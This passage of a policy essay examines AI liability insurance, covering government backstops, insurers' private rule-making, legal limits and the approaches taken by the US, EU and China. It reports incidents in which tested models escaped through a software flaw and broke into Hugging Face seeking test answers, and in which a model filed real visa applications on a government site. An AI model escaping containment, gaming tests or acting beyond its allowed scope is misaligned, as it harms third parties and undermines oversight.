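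The fees could not realistically pay for the disasters. At $100 million for each of ten training runs a year, collecting $1 trillion would take 1,000 years, even if none of the money went to research. Taxpayers would have to cover the rest, so legislators would be committing the public to a very large debt. Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction. For that risk, the fee is only a tax that discourages dangerous training runs.

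### A backstop like the one for terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard business policies at no extra charge. The 11 September attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. According to Trout, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

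Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and promised that the federal government would share the largest losses. Insurers have since developed models of terrorism risk, and some evidence suggests that they now charge different industries different prices. Underwriters told researchers that the models were very uncertain but better than nothing.

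CSIS includes a government backstop in its AI policy package. A backstop could help insurers with losses that exceed their capital or hit many customers at once. It would do little about harms that create no legal claim, because insurers would have no payouts for the government to share.

The owner of an office building can do little to prevent a terrorist attack, so insuring the building probably doesn't make an attack much more likely. An AI developer, however, controls much of the risk it creates. If government promised to pay for the worst AI disasters without charging developers, it would weaken their incentive to prevent those disasters and subsidise the most dangerous projects.

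Public officials would also have to decide what counts as an AI disaster. The terrorism programme pays only after the Treasury certifies that an attack was an act of terrorism. After a blackout involving an AI agent, the equivalent official might have to decide whether the cause was a faulty model, a careless grid operator or a foreign attack. That decision could shift billions of dollars in costs to taxpayers. Legislators would have to set in advance how much insurers would pay before the government did, and whether the government would recover its share from AI companies.

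### Is a refusal to insure a useful brake?

If no insurer will cover a project, perhaps nobody should go ahead with it. AI Frontiers similarly suggests that if investors refused to buy catastrophe bonds at plausible prices, the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Such refusals deserve attention because insurers and investors have money at stake.

But a refusal may reflect ignorance more than danger. Insurers raised O'Hare's rate 275-fold after September 2001 because they had noticed a risk they had previously overlooked and did not yet know how to price it, not because an attack had become 275 times more likely. Investors might likewise reject an AI bond because its trigger was unclear, or because a disaster would also reduce the value of their technology shares.

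A refusal to insure also stops only companies that need insurance. American utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without it, so insurers' reluctance held back the industry until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Frontier AI developers have carried on despite insurers' reluctance. OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars with at most $300 million of cover for AI risks. In the prospectus it filed to sell shares, Anthropic warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A small company that needs insurance to win contracts might have to stop, even if its product were much less dangerous.

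Compulsory insurance would stop even the largest developers if insurers refused to cover them. Trout describes halting AI development for lack of insurance as a "pyrrhic victory", but someone who considers frontier AI too dangerous might welcome it. Legislators would have to decide when writing the law whether to let such a halt stand, give developers time to form a mutual insurer, or end it with a government promise to pay.

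## Who has the right to decide how much AI risk the public bears?

AI developers currently make most of the decisions about how much AI risk the public bears. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but chose not to release it widely. No regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back or stopped a wide release, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. The US government later used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newer models, so it has some power over releases. But it had written no general rule about how dangerous a model may be.

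An insurer would add an outside opinion. But it would also be a private company, and the people a dangerous model might harm would have no more say over the insurer than they have over Anthropic.

### People outside the contract

The insurer and the developer negotiate a policy's price, safeguards and exclusions, and either can refuse the deal, but someone who might die in a pandemic that an AI model helped to start can't negotiate or refuse. Weil points out in AI Frontiers that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never agreed to it. Electrical appliances are different, because a toaster would usually burn the person who bought it.

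Governments don't ask for each person's consent either. When an agency licenses a chemical plant, some of the neighbours may object and still have to live beside it. They get a procedure instead. American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, give reasons for the final version and defend it in court if someone sues. An insurer doesn't owe the public any of this. AIUC publishes its safety standard, but an insurer can keep secret its reasons for accepting a developer, the price and the exclusions.

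CSIS writes that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Good governance is becoming a prerequisite for AI insurance, according to Armilla AI's *From Paper Policies to Real Oversight* (2026). An insurer might therefore turn down a start-up because it disliked how the start-up supervised its product, even if no one had shown that the product was dangerous. The start-up might never learn why. Exclusions can affect a whole market in the same way. They take effect when policies renew, and AI Central's *The coverage gap* notes that this requires no legislative process.

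In 2025, Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology examined who makes these decisions. According to Dawson and Wahl's summary of their work, actuaries estimate the likelihood and cost of a loss, often from substitute data because AI has little loss history. Lawyers negotiate what the policy covers while the law is still unsettled. Underwriters then accept or refuse the customer and choose which controls to require, often case by case. Bogen and Park expect that the precautions companies must take to get and keep insurance will shape the whole field of AI.

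Some of these technical choices are also choices about values. Suppose an actuary has no record of claims over biased hiring software and uses data-breach claims instead. An employer will then pay a lower premium for protecting applicants' data but not for treating them fairly, even if nobody at the insurer decided that fairness matters less.

### Ten deaths that cost less than two

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI agent to decide which patients doctors see first. One fault in the agent delays treatment for retired patients and kills ten of them a year. Another delays treatment for working-age patients and kills two a year. Every family sues and wins. Courts award an average of $500,000 for each retired patient and $4 million for each younger one, because damages for a death depend heavily on the income the family lost.

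| Fault | Deaths a year | Damages a year | Cost of fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays for retired patients | 10 | $5 million | $6 million |
| Delays for working-age patients | 2 | $8 million | $6 million |

The hospital group has full insurance at a price that matches its expected claims. Fixing the fault that kills two people saves the group $2 million a year, while fixing the one that kills ten would lose it $1 million a year, so it fixes only the first. This decision doesn't result from mispricing, exclusions, policy limits or missing data.

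An agency that valued every death equally would require both repairs. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued each death that a safety rule prevents at more than $13 million. At $13 million per death, preventing the ten deaths is worth $130 million a year and preventing the other two, $26 million.

Public officials don't always value lives equally. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 percent less than those of younger people in an analysis of air-pollution plans. Critics, who could read the analysis, called this the "senior death discount", and the agency dropped the method in 2003. The hospital's insurer applies a much larger discount, but it isn't stated anywhere because it is part of the average payout.

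Legislators can also set low penalties for grave harms, though voters can at least find out who set them. California caps penalties at $1 million, even for the deadliest incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If more than 50 people die, that is less than $20,000 per death. The company could owe more than the penalty, because families could still sue for damages.

### Does the law already make the important choices?

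Supporters of insurance can answer that courts and legislatures decide what a death is worth, and insurers only turn those decisions into prices. The hospital example supports them. If the legislature set a minimum award of $1 million for every death, the fault affecting retired patients would cost $10 million a year in damages, and the hospital would save money by fixing it.

This answer is convincing about the size of damages, but less so about exclusions and safeguards, which the law mostly leaves to the insurance contract, or about harms for which nobody can sue.

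In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways the law can protect something. It can forbid others to take the thing without the owner's consent, or it can let them take it and pay compensation. Liability insurance works the second way. That may be enough when an AI agent loses someone's money, since the victim can be paid back, but when an agent kills someone, the compensation goes to somebody else. A legislature that thinks people have a right not to face a certain danger has to prohibit the activity that creates it, because a premium only makes the activity more expensive.

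Legislators could also give insurers democratic authority by passing an insurance mandate, but how much authority depends on what the statute specifies. If it requires only $2 billion of cover, legislators have set an amount without deciding which dangers are acceptable.

The release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is an example. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy and run the model. Weil would have the insurer reassess a developer before it moved from selling access to a model to publishing its weights. The insurer might refuse to cover the release, since nobody can recall the copies. If the law also barred developers from operating without insurance, that refusal would amount to a ban on open frontier models. Such a ban might be wise, but it would affect researchers, competitors and foreign governments, and Congress would never have voted on it.

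Even some supporters of private oversight accept this. Fathom campaigns for licensed private verifiers, but its *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes the choice of which risks to accept as a question of values. Fathom thinks private companies can supply technical knowledge but that only government can supply democratic legitimacy.

### Who supervises the insurers?

State regulators in the US monitor whether insurers are solvent and treat consumers fairly, but they generally don't tell insurers which risks to cover. The consumers they protect are policyholders, which in frontier AI would mean the developers, not the people their models might hurt.

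In December 2023, the national association of state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin on AI governance, testing and bias. It covers insurers' own use of AI, for example in setting prices, but not the AI systems of the companies they insure. Even in that narrower area, Swedloff finds that insurers' use of AI and big data has undermined existing consumer protections and that regulators are struggling to adapt.

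Weil is somewhat reassured that insurers already file their prices and policy wording with state regulators. This would help less with AI than with cars. Trout expects the first AI policies to come from excess and surplus insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, and states exempt these insurers from most filing requirements. A legislature that wanted officials to see how an AI insurer judged a developer would have to pass a law requiring the insurer to disclose it.

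Public agencies can also be secretive. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, and the government used export controls against Anthropic's models. Hadfield's proposed register of frontier models would be confidential to the government, so the public would learn little from it directly. An insurer that published its standards and explained why it refused coverage could be more open than either.

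Openness is only part of accountability, however. Better disclosure would let the public see where its interests conflict with those of an insurer's owners, but it would not remove the conflict. A government official may lawfully weigh every harm a model could do, including harms that would cost the government nothing. An insurer's directors answer to shareholders or members, who could reasonably object if the directors spent heavily to protect strangers from a disaster that the insurer's policies excluded.

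### Can government hand this power to a private insurer?

American constitutional law limits how much public power a legislature can give private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court objected especially to producers regulating their own competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

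The Supreme Court applied much the same distinction in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company calculates how much money the federal telephone subsidy programme needs, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision, so the Court allowed the arrangement.

An ordinary insurance mandate probably doesn't raise this problem. Massachusetts has required drivers to carry liability insurance since 1927, and insurers there choose their customers and prices within state limits. Trout's narrow mandate would be easier to challenge, because developers could not operate without meeting a monopoly insurer's conditions. Trout sees an advantage in a monopoly that would "concentrate private regulatory power", but that concentration might lead a court to review the mandate more closely, particularly if the insurer were a mutual through which AI companies set conditions for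 their rivals.

An AI mutual's power to expel members would be its power most vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority from expelling a securities firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision. The court thought the firm would probably win its argument that expulsion without prior review gave a private body too much power. If an AI mutual could put a developer out of business by cancelling its cover, Congress would be safer giving an agency the power to review the cancellation first. That agency would need staff who could judge whether the mutual's technical reasons were sound.

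These cases concern federal power. A state mandate would have to satisfy the state's own constitution, and some state courts are stricter than federal courts. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down a scheme that let a private foundation charge cotton growers to fund the eradication of boll weevils, a crop pest. The factors the court considered included whether the foundation had a financial interest in its decisions and whether public officials could review them.

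A developer that wanted only a fair hearing would face a different difficulty, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds government, not private companies. In *American Manufacturers Mutual v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers in Pennsylvania complained that insurers had withheld payment for medical treatment while reviewing whether it was necessary. State law required employers to provide for workers' compensation and allowed the insurers to withhold payment. The Supreme Court still held that the insurers were acting privately, so the workers had no constitutional right to notice and a hearing from them.

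A legislature can create a right to challenge an insurer's decision. In Massachusetts, a driver whose insurer blames him for an accident and raises his premium can appeal to a state board. An AI law could give developers a similar appeal. It could also let outsiders challenge a decision to insure a dangerous project, which would do more for the people who bear the risk.

### What competition law allows

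Until 1944, American insurers generally assumed that federal competition law didn't apply to them. The Supreme Court ruled that year that it did, and Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. The Act exempts only "the business of insurance", and only to the extent that state law regulates that business. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, as Trout notes. To decide whether a practice counts as the business of insurance, courts ask whether it spreads risk, whether it is central to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only the insurance industry.

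An AI mutual would do some things that fit this description and others that don't.

| What the mutual or its members might do | Would the Act probably protect it? |
|---|---|
| Pool claims data and set premiums | Yes, if a state regulates the mutual |
| Require a safety test as a condition of cover | Uncertain, because the test also affects competition between developers |
| Agree to delay new models or fix the price of AI services | No |
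| Persuade cloud companies to stop serving an uninsured rival | No |

In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), several states accused insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to remove certain pollution cover and cover for late claims from standard business policies. The Supreme Court said that insurers who jointly refuse to sell except on agreed terms aren't necessarily running a boycott, but they are if they also refuse unrelated business to put pressure on someone. The McCarran-Ferguson Act may therefore protect insurers that adopt the same AI exclusion together, so businesses can't count on federal competition law to restore their cover.

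Conduct outside the exemption isn't automatically illegal. Courts often weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to competition, and they might allow a shared safety test. But they have rejected safety as an excuse for ending competition. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed to slow down because their race was dangerous would face the same objection, unless Congress wrote them an exemption.

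### Would government lose the ability to regulate?

Private oversight could also leave government without the expertise to take over in an emergency. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, made this argument in his 2025 Dispatch article *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, which criticised the plan for licensed private bodies in California's SB 813. If such bodies do the technical work, he argues, officials have less reason to follow the technology or keep in touch with experts, and legislators grow complacent. But only government can lawfully intervene when the danger is serious enough.

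Leicht's case against SB 813 applies only partly to insurance. He points out that the bill's shield from lawsuits attracts developers only while lawsuits remain unpredictable and frightening, so the bill discourages government from making liability law clearer. Compulsory insurance offers no such shield, and insurers can price liability more easily when the law is clear. Leicht also objects that private bodies can't stop a reckless release. But an insurer could threaten to cancel a developer's cover, and a statute could forbid the developer to operate without it.

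His point about motives does apply here. Developers who believe their next model will transform history may not care much about a lawsuit years later. A premium of $200 million a year might not trouble them either.

The history of cyber insurance gives Leicht's worry some support. Officials mostly waited for insurers, which they thought were much better able than government to improve companies' security. But Congress had debated cybersecurity since the mid-1990s and passed only narrow measures, so it might have been just as slow without insurers.

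Nuclear power is evidence against the worry that government will lose its expertise if insurers also inspect for safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its own engineers and inspectors for decades while insurers inspected the same plants. It needed them because no reactor could run without its licence. Government seems more likely to lose its expertise where the law gives officials no regular work that requires it.

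Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but immediately start building the capacity to regulate. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years. If governments wait until the danger is obvious, they will probably be too late, or will panic and pass harsh rules that don't work. Winter and Bullock think the stakes are so high that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted could still be worth paying for.

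This reasoning holds whether or not insurers handle everyday oversight. Government has to replace insurers if they do it badly, and even if they do it well, officials still need to understand their reports and deal with the disasters that no insurer covers. Winter and Bullock also warn that regulatory systems are hard to change. An insurance mandate would probably be hard to change too, because a mutual with staff, reserves and influential members would resist being replaced.

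### Insurers as test beds for public rules

Trout replies that insurers sometimes act as "laboratories for future regulation", testing rules that government can later require of everyone, as it did with airbags.

Fire safety is the best example of how insurance-based governance can also meet the demand for legitimacy, because private experts write the rules but elected officials decide whether to make them binding. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model codes. The codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Most governments do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces the codes and set premiums accordingly.

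In cybersecurity, public regulators have sometimes acted before insurers. New York's financial regulator required banks and insurers to protect remote access with multi-factor authentication from 2018, before most cyber insurers made it a condition of cover. If officials had waited for insurers to try the requirement first, they would have acted later.

Government also can't learn from an insurer's experiment unless the insurer shares the results, which it may be reluctant to do because claims data are commercially valuable. Even with the results, government needs staff who can tell whether a safeguard prevented losses or whether careful companies were more likely to adopt it. Trout's reply therefore depends on government keeping the expertise that his critics fear it will lose.

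Letting insurers experiment with safeguards works best for frequent, modest losses. If insurers try two ways of limiting an AI agent's spending, data from a few thousand customers might show within a year or two which works better, and a policy can repay the money lost when a limit fails. Trials of safeguards against engineered pandemics would not produce such results, because decades might pass without a disaster under either a good safeguard or a bad one. If the bad one failed, people who had never agreed to the trial would die.

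## How can public rules and insurance be combined, and what have governments chosen?

A government can require a minimum level of safety from every AI company and rely on liability law to make the most dangerous companies do more. Shavell argued for this combination in 1984, reasoning that the minimum raises safety at companies that lawsuits deter too little, and liability gives the others an incentive to exceed it. Insurance can strengthen or weaken that incentive, depending on how insurers set prices.

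### A minimum standard with liability on top

Suppose three retailers, a bank and a start-up each run an AI agent that moves customers' money. Each agent has a 2 percent yearly chance of a serious failure, which would do $400 million of harm at a retailer and $1 billion at the bank or the start-up. A basic safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 percent. A stronger one costs another $3 million and cuts it to 0.5 percent.

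The basic safeguard is worth its cost at all five companies. The stronger one prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year at the bank and at the start-up, but only $2 million at each retailer, so ideally the retailers would skip it. A public agency can't tell in advance which companies are more dangerous, so it has to set one rule for all of them. Under strict liability, each company pays for whatever harm it does, but the start-up has only $150 million to pay with.

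| Arrangement | Each retailer takes | The bank takes | The start-up takes | Avoidable cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Basic | Both | Neither | $10 million |
| Rule requiring the basic safeguard, no liability | Basic | Basic | Basic | $4 million |
| Rule requiring both, no liability | Both | Both | Both | $3 million |
| Basic rule plus liability | Basic | Both | Basic | $2 million |
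| The same, and the start-up has $500 million of cover priced on risk | Basic | Both | Both | Nothing |
| Basic rule plus liability, and everyone has full cover priced on revenue | Basic | Basic | Basic | $4 million |

The agency does best to require both safeguards if there is no liability, even though this wastes $1 million a year at each retailer. With liability, it does better to require only the basic safeguard, because the bank adds the stronger one anyway. The start-up installs only the basic safeguard, as the rule requires.

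A $500 million policy fixes this if the insurer's premium exactly matches the risk. The stronger safeguard then saves the start-up $3.25 million a year in premiums and expected losses, slightly more than it costs. With a $50 million policy, the highest limit that CSIS found among specialist AI insurers, the safeguard would save only $1 million a year, so the start-up would stay at the minimum.

Insurance priced on revenue has the opposite effect. The stronger safeguard would not lower the bank's premium, so the bank would drop it. Every company would then do the minimum, and the agency would have done better to require both safeguards. An agency that sets a low minimum because it relies on liability therefore needs to know how insurers set premiums.

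### Regulation first, liability second

Some supporters of using both still think one matters more. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write that if they had to choose between administrative regulation and tort law for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation. (Tort law is the law under which injured people sue for damages.)

They give several reasons. A victim has to trace the harm back through the user and the company that deployed the model to the developer. If a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. Judges sometimes limit a company's liability for enormous losses because they think full liability would be unfair. Court cases can also take years, and most settle before a judge rules on what the law requires. Each of these problems also weakens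 a liability insurer's reason to prevent harm.

But van der Merwe and colleagues would keep liability even after a good regulator was in place. Courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that ignores the agency risks damages as well as a fine. Its insurer then has a reason to check that it follows the rule, which would help an agency with few inspectors. Following the rule usually doesn't fully protect a company from liability, so the company also has a reason to do more than the rule requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be cautious about making compliance a full defence, because that would remove this reason.

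In a hypothetical case from 2024, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test and damages other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models with their safety guardrails switched off. According to CSIS, the models themselves got out through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, where they believed the test's answers were stored. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for the community's defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote.

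### What insurers need from government

Insurers first need information about incidents like this one. The public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. If government doesn't compel companies to report, each insurer knows mainly about its own customers' claims. Losses are also hard to price because they vary so much. False statements by AI systems cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and led to a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

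Insurers also need clear liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a retailer pays $200,000 a year for a model and a fault in it costs the retailer $10 million, the retailer can recover at most $200,000. The retailer's insurer may have to pay much of the rest, but it has no contract with OpenAI and can't demand a safer model. OpenAI's own insurer could demand one but has little at stake. These terms don't bind third parties like Hugging Face, but a third party still has to show that the law makes the developer responsible.

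Public minimum standards keep insurers from winning customers by demanding less of them. Without such standards, cyber insurers competed on price and coverage. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. If only one insurer had refused to reimburse ransoms, it would have been less attractive to customers, but a law against reimbursement would have applied to all insurers.

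The remaining option is for governments to make insurance compulsory and support the insurers who provide it. Overconfident developers can skip insurance if it is voluntary, and insurers may refuse to sell enough of it without state support. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, wants governments to require liability insurance for AI developers, as they do for nuclear plant operators. He thinks insurers' checks would push developers to invest more in safety.

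### The four parts of the CSIS package

CSIS proposes four measures, none of which is compulsory insurance. One is licensing independent verification organizations. Fathom, which developed the idea of these organizations, paid for the research.

CSIS would start with an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report routine incidents voluntarily, as American pilots have reported near misses to a system run by NASA since 1976. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year because it removes the names and pilots get some protection from punishment. A new law would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

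An insurer needs more than a list of incidents to set a price. If the database contains 200 mistaken refunds, the insurer also needs to know whether 10,000 agents or 10 million were handling refunds, and which safeguards they had. CSIS argues that AI incidents can be shared more freely than cyber incidents because attackers learn little from them. This is true of a chatbot that gets a medical code wrong, but much less true of a model that breaks out of a test through an unknown software flaw.

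CSIS also proposes protecting the compulsory reports from use in lawsuits. Companies would probably report more honestly, but a victim might lose the best evidence of what went wrong, which would weaken liability. Legislators could reduce this conflict by protecting only the report and still allowing the company's logs and emails as evidence.

CSIS also wants state insurance commissioners and federal officials to agree how broad AI exclusions should be. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover because someone mentioned AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. The officials would identify what businesses can't insure and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London began requiring the same for cyber risks in 2019. Some insurers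 would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least know that before a loss.

The third measure is the federal backstop, which would have three layers. An insurer would pay first, frontier AI companies would then jointly pay into a pool after the disaster, and the government would cover the rest. CSIS cites figures from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* of roughly $500 million for the first layer and the low tens of billions of dollars for the second.

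| Layer | Share of a $50 billion disaster, with a $20 billion industry pool |
|---|---|
| Private insurance | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $20 billion |
| Federal government | $29.5 billion |

The industry layer would do more for safety than the insurance layer. In the earlier example, a $100 million measure halved a 1 percent yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster. It would save the insurer only $2.5 million a year but the pool $100 million, which together is slightly more than the measure costs. If five developers shared the pool equally, each would have a reason to make the others take the measure. Each would also owe $4 billion after a disaster, and if one couldn't pay, the others or taxpayers would have to cover its share. The pool would be much less useful if developers could opt out.

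CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but wait for loss data before putting it into effect. It also wants the law to define in advance which failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who decides. Otherwise, courts might take years to settle who pays. The drug company Merck's dispute over a 2017 cyberattack ended only in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear it.

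The fourth measure combines the licensed verifiers with faster work on the standards they would check against. According to CSIS, the biggest obstacle to AI insurance is that insurers don't know what their customers are doing. A verifier could help with that, but it couldn't make an insurer sell enough cover for a catastrophe.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears of AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. CSIS replies that its measures would only bring that market forward, and that a backstop nobody needed would cost nothing. The claim about cost is too optimistic, because a developer that expects the government to pay $29.5 billion after a disaster has less reason to prevent one, even in years when the government pays nothing.

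### California chose disclosure over liability

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill close to Shavell's combination that would have imposed safety duties and allowed the state to sue. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff report that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said the first was more about liability and the second more about transparency.

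Schwarcz and Wolff welcome the change, because their study of cyber insurance led them to expect more from mandatory reporting than from liability. But reporting doesn't make a developer pay for harm, and SB 53 did not replace the liability rules that California dropped with SB 1047, so victims still have to rely on ordinary tort law.

SB 53 also doesn't require companies to report some of the incidents that insurers would most like to study. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold for compulsory reports. The breach did no mass harm, but an insurer could learn a great deal about containment from it. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

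Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois and New York also require outside audits, but neither state licenses the auditors or says what legal effect a bad audit has.

### Washington turned to lawsuits, then softened its tone

The Trump administration's position on liability has shifted several times in 2026. In March, the White House published a national AI framework recommending that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully (Tran 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). A state law that followed this recommendation would remove many claims over cybercrime and weapons, which would also remove insurers' reason to ask for safeguards against misuse.

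By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was telling Congress that holding developers liable was the best way to guarantee safety. He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). President Trump also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control.

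Existing law may not support this policy. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Weil warned nobody might be liable when an agent did something a person could be prosecuted for. Courts also have few precedents for dividing blame between the developer and the business that used the model. Insurers can charge extra for this uncertainty but can't resolve it. The administration can't create new rights to sue without Congress.

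In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website during a test that was meant to use a practice form. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents.

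In mid-November, the task force took a gentler approach, recommending that agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of Emergent, a software company. This seems to apply to enforcement by agencies, so victims could presumably still sue. If so, it resembles the bargain NASA offers pilots, and it could produce useful data. Insurers would benefit only if the government shared the data with them.

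Besides relying on liability, the administration has used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. Members of Congress are considering both approaches.

| Federal proposal | What it would do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Let victims and public officials sue over harm from AI systems, without prescribing safety steps | Senate bill |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills | Senate bill |
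| CLAIM Act | Hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care | House draft, October 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, with civil penalties | House discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Create a duty to design against catastrophic risks and let government block some models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

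A Senate Judiciary Committee summary presents the AI LEAD Act as leaving companies free to choose their own precautions, which is Shavell's argument for liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act would help people outside the contract sue. Its sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, also co-wrote the Great American AI Act, and *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists injunctions among that draft's penalties. Together, the two drafts would impose public duties on the largest developers and add strict liability, which is close to Shavell's combination.

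The Senate negotiators' plan is the most direct form of regulation in the table. Under it, federal courts would be involved when the government wanted to block a model (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

### Europe kept the rules and dropped the liability law

The European Union planned to pair its AI Act with an AI Liability Directive. The Act sets safety duties that apply before harm occurs. The directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped victims after it by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission formally withdrew the directive on 16 July 2025, and the EU has also postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

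Europe still has some liability law for AI. In 2024 the EU updated its Product Liability Directive to cover software and AI systems, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was negligent. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor whom CSIS cites, says the update keeps the limits that made the old directive largely ineffective. Claims outside the updated directive depend on 27 sets of national law, which makes it harder for an insurer to offer one policy across the EU.

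EU incident reporting also has a gap. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that the rules don't require an independent investigation, so the authorities may not learn exactly why a model escaped.

### Has any government required AI developers to insure?

Some governments require insurance or its equivalent for particular uses of AI. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. They can do this with an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's promise to pay) or proof that they can cover the loss themselves. A rich company can therefore comply without an outside insurer, and captives would create the same loophole in a mandate for frontier developers.

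In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for a broader law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. Its resolution had no legal force, and the Commission left the requirement out of its 2022 proposal, promising only to review the question later. That review was dropped when the Commission withdrew the proposal.

Compulsory insurance for frontier developers is still only a proposal. SB 53 doesn't require it, and CSIS, which compares American, European and Chinese policy, mentions it only as Bengio's proposal. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarizes a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, among other thresholds. The summary lists no duty to insure, so a developer with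 few assets would still have little to lose from the largest disasters.

China uses insurance mainly to spread AI faster. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. They want specialised policies and a national reserve to support insurers. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed copyright or damaged someone's reputation. Such cover could make companies more willing to use AI, but it could also make them less careful unless insurers check safeguards or charge more for riskier systems.

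None of these governments has made insurers the main enforcers of AI safety. Insurers have also done less so far than CSIS suggests when it describes insurance as already the most important regulator of how American businesses use AI. CSIS bases this on insurers obtaining permission to exclude AI from coverage. But AIG says it has no current plans to use the exclusion it has permission for, and most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September. Where exclusions do apply, they may discourage a business from using AI, but they give it no guidance on using AI safely.
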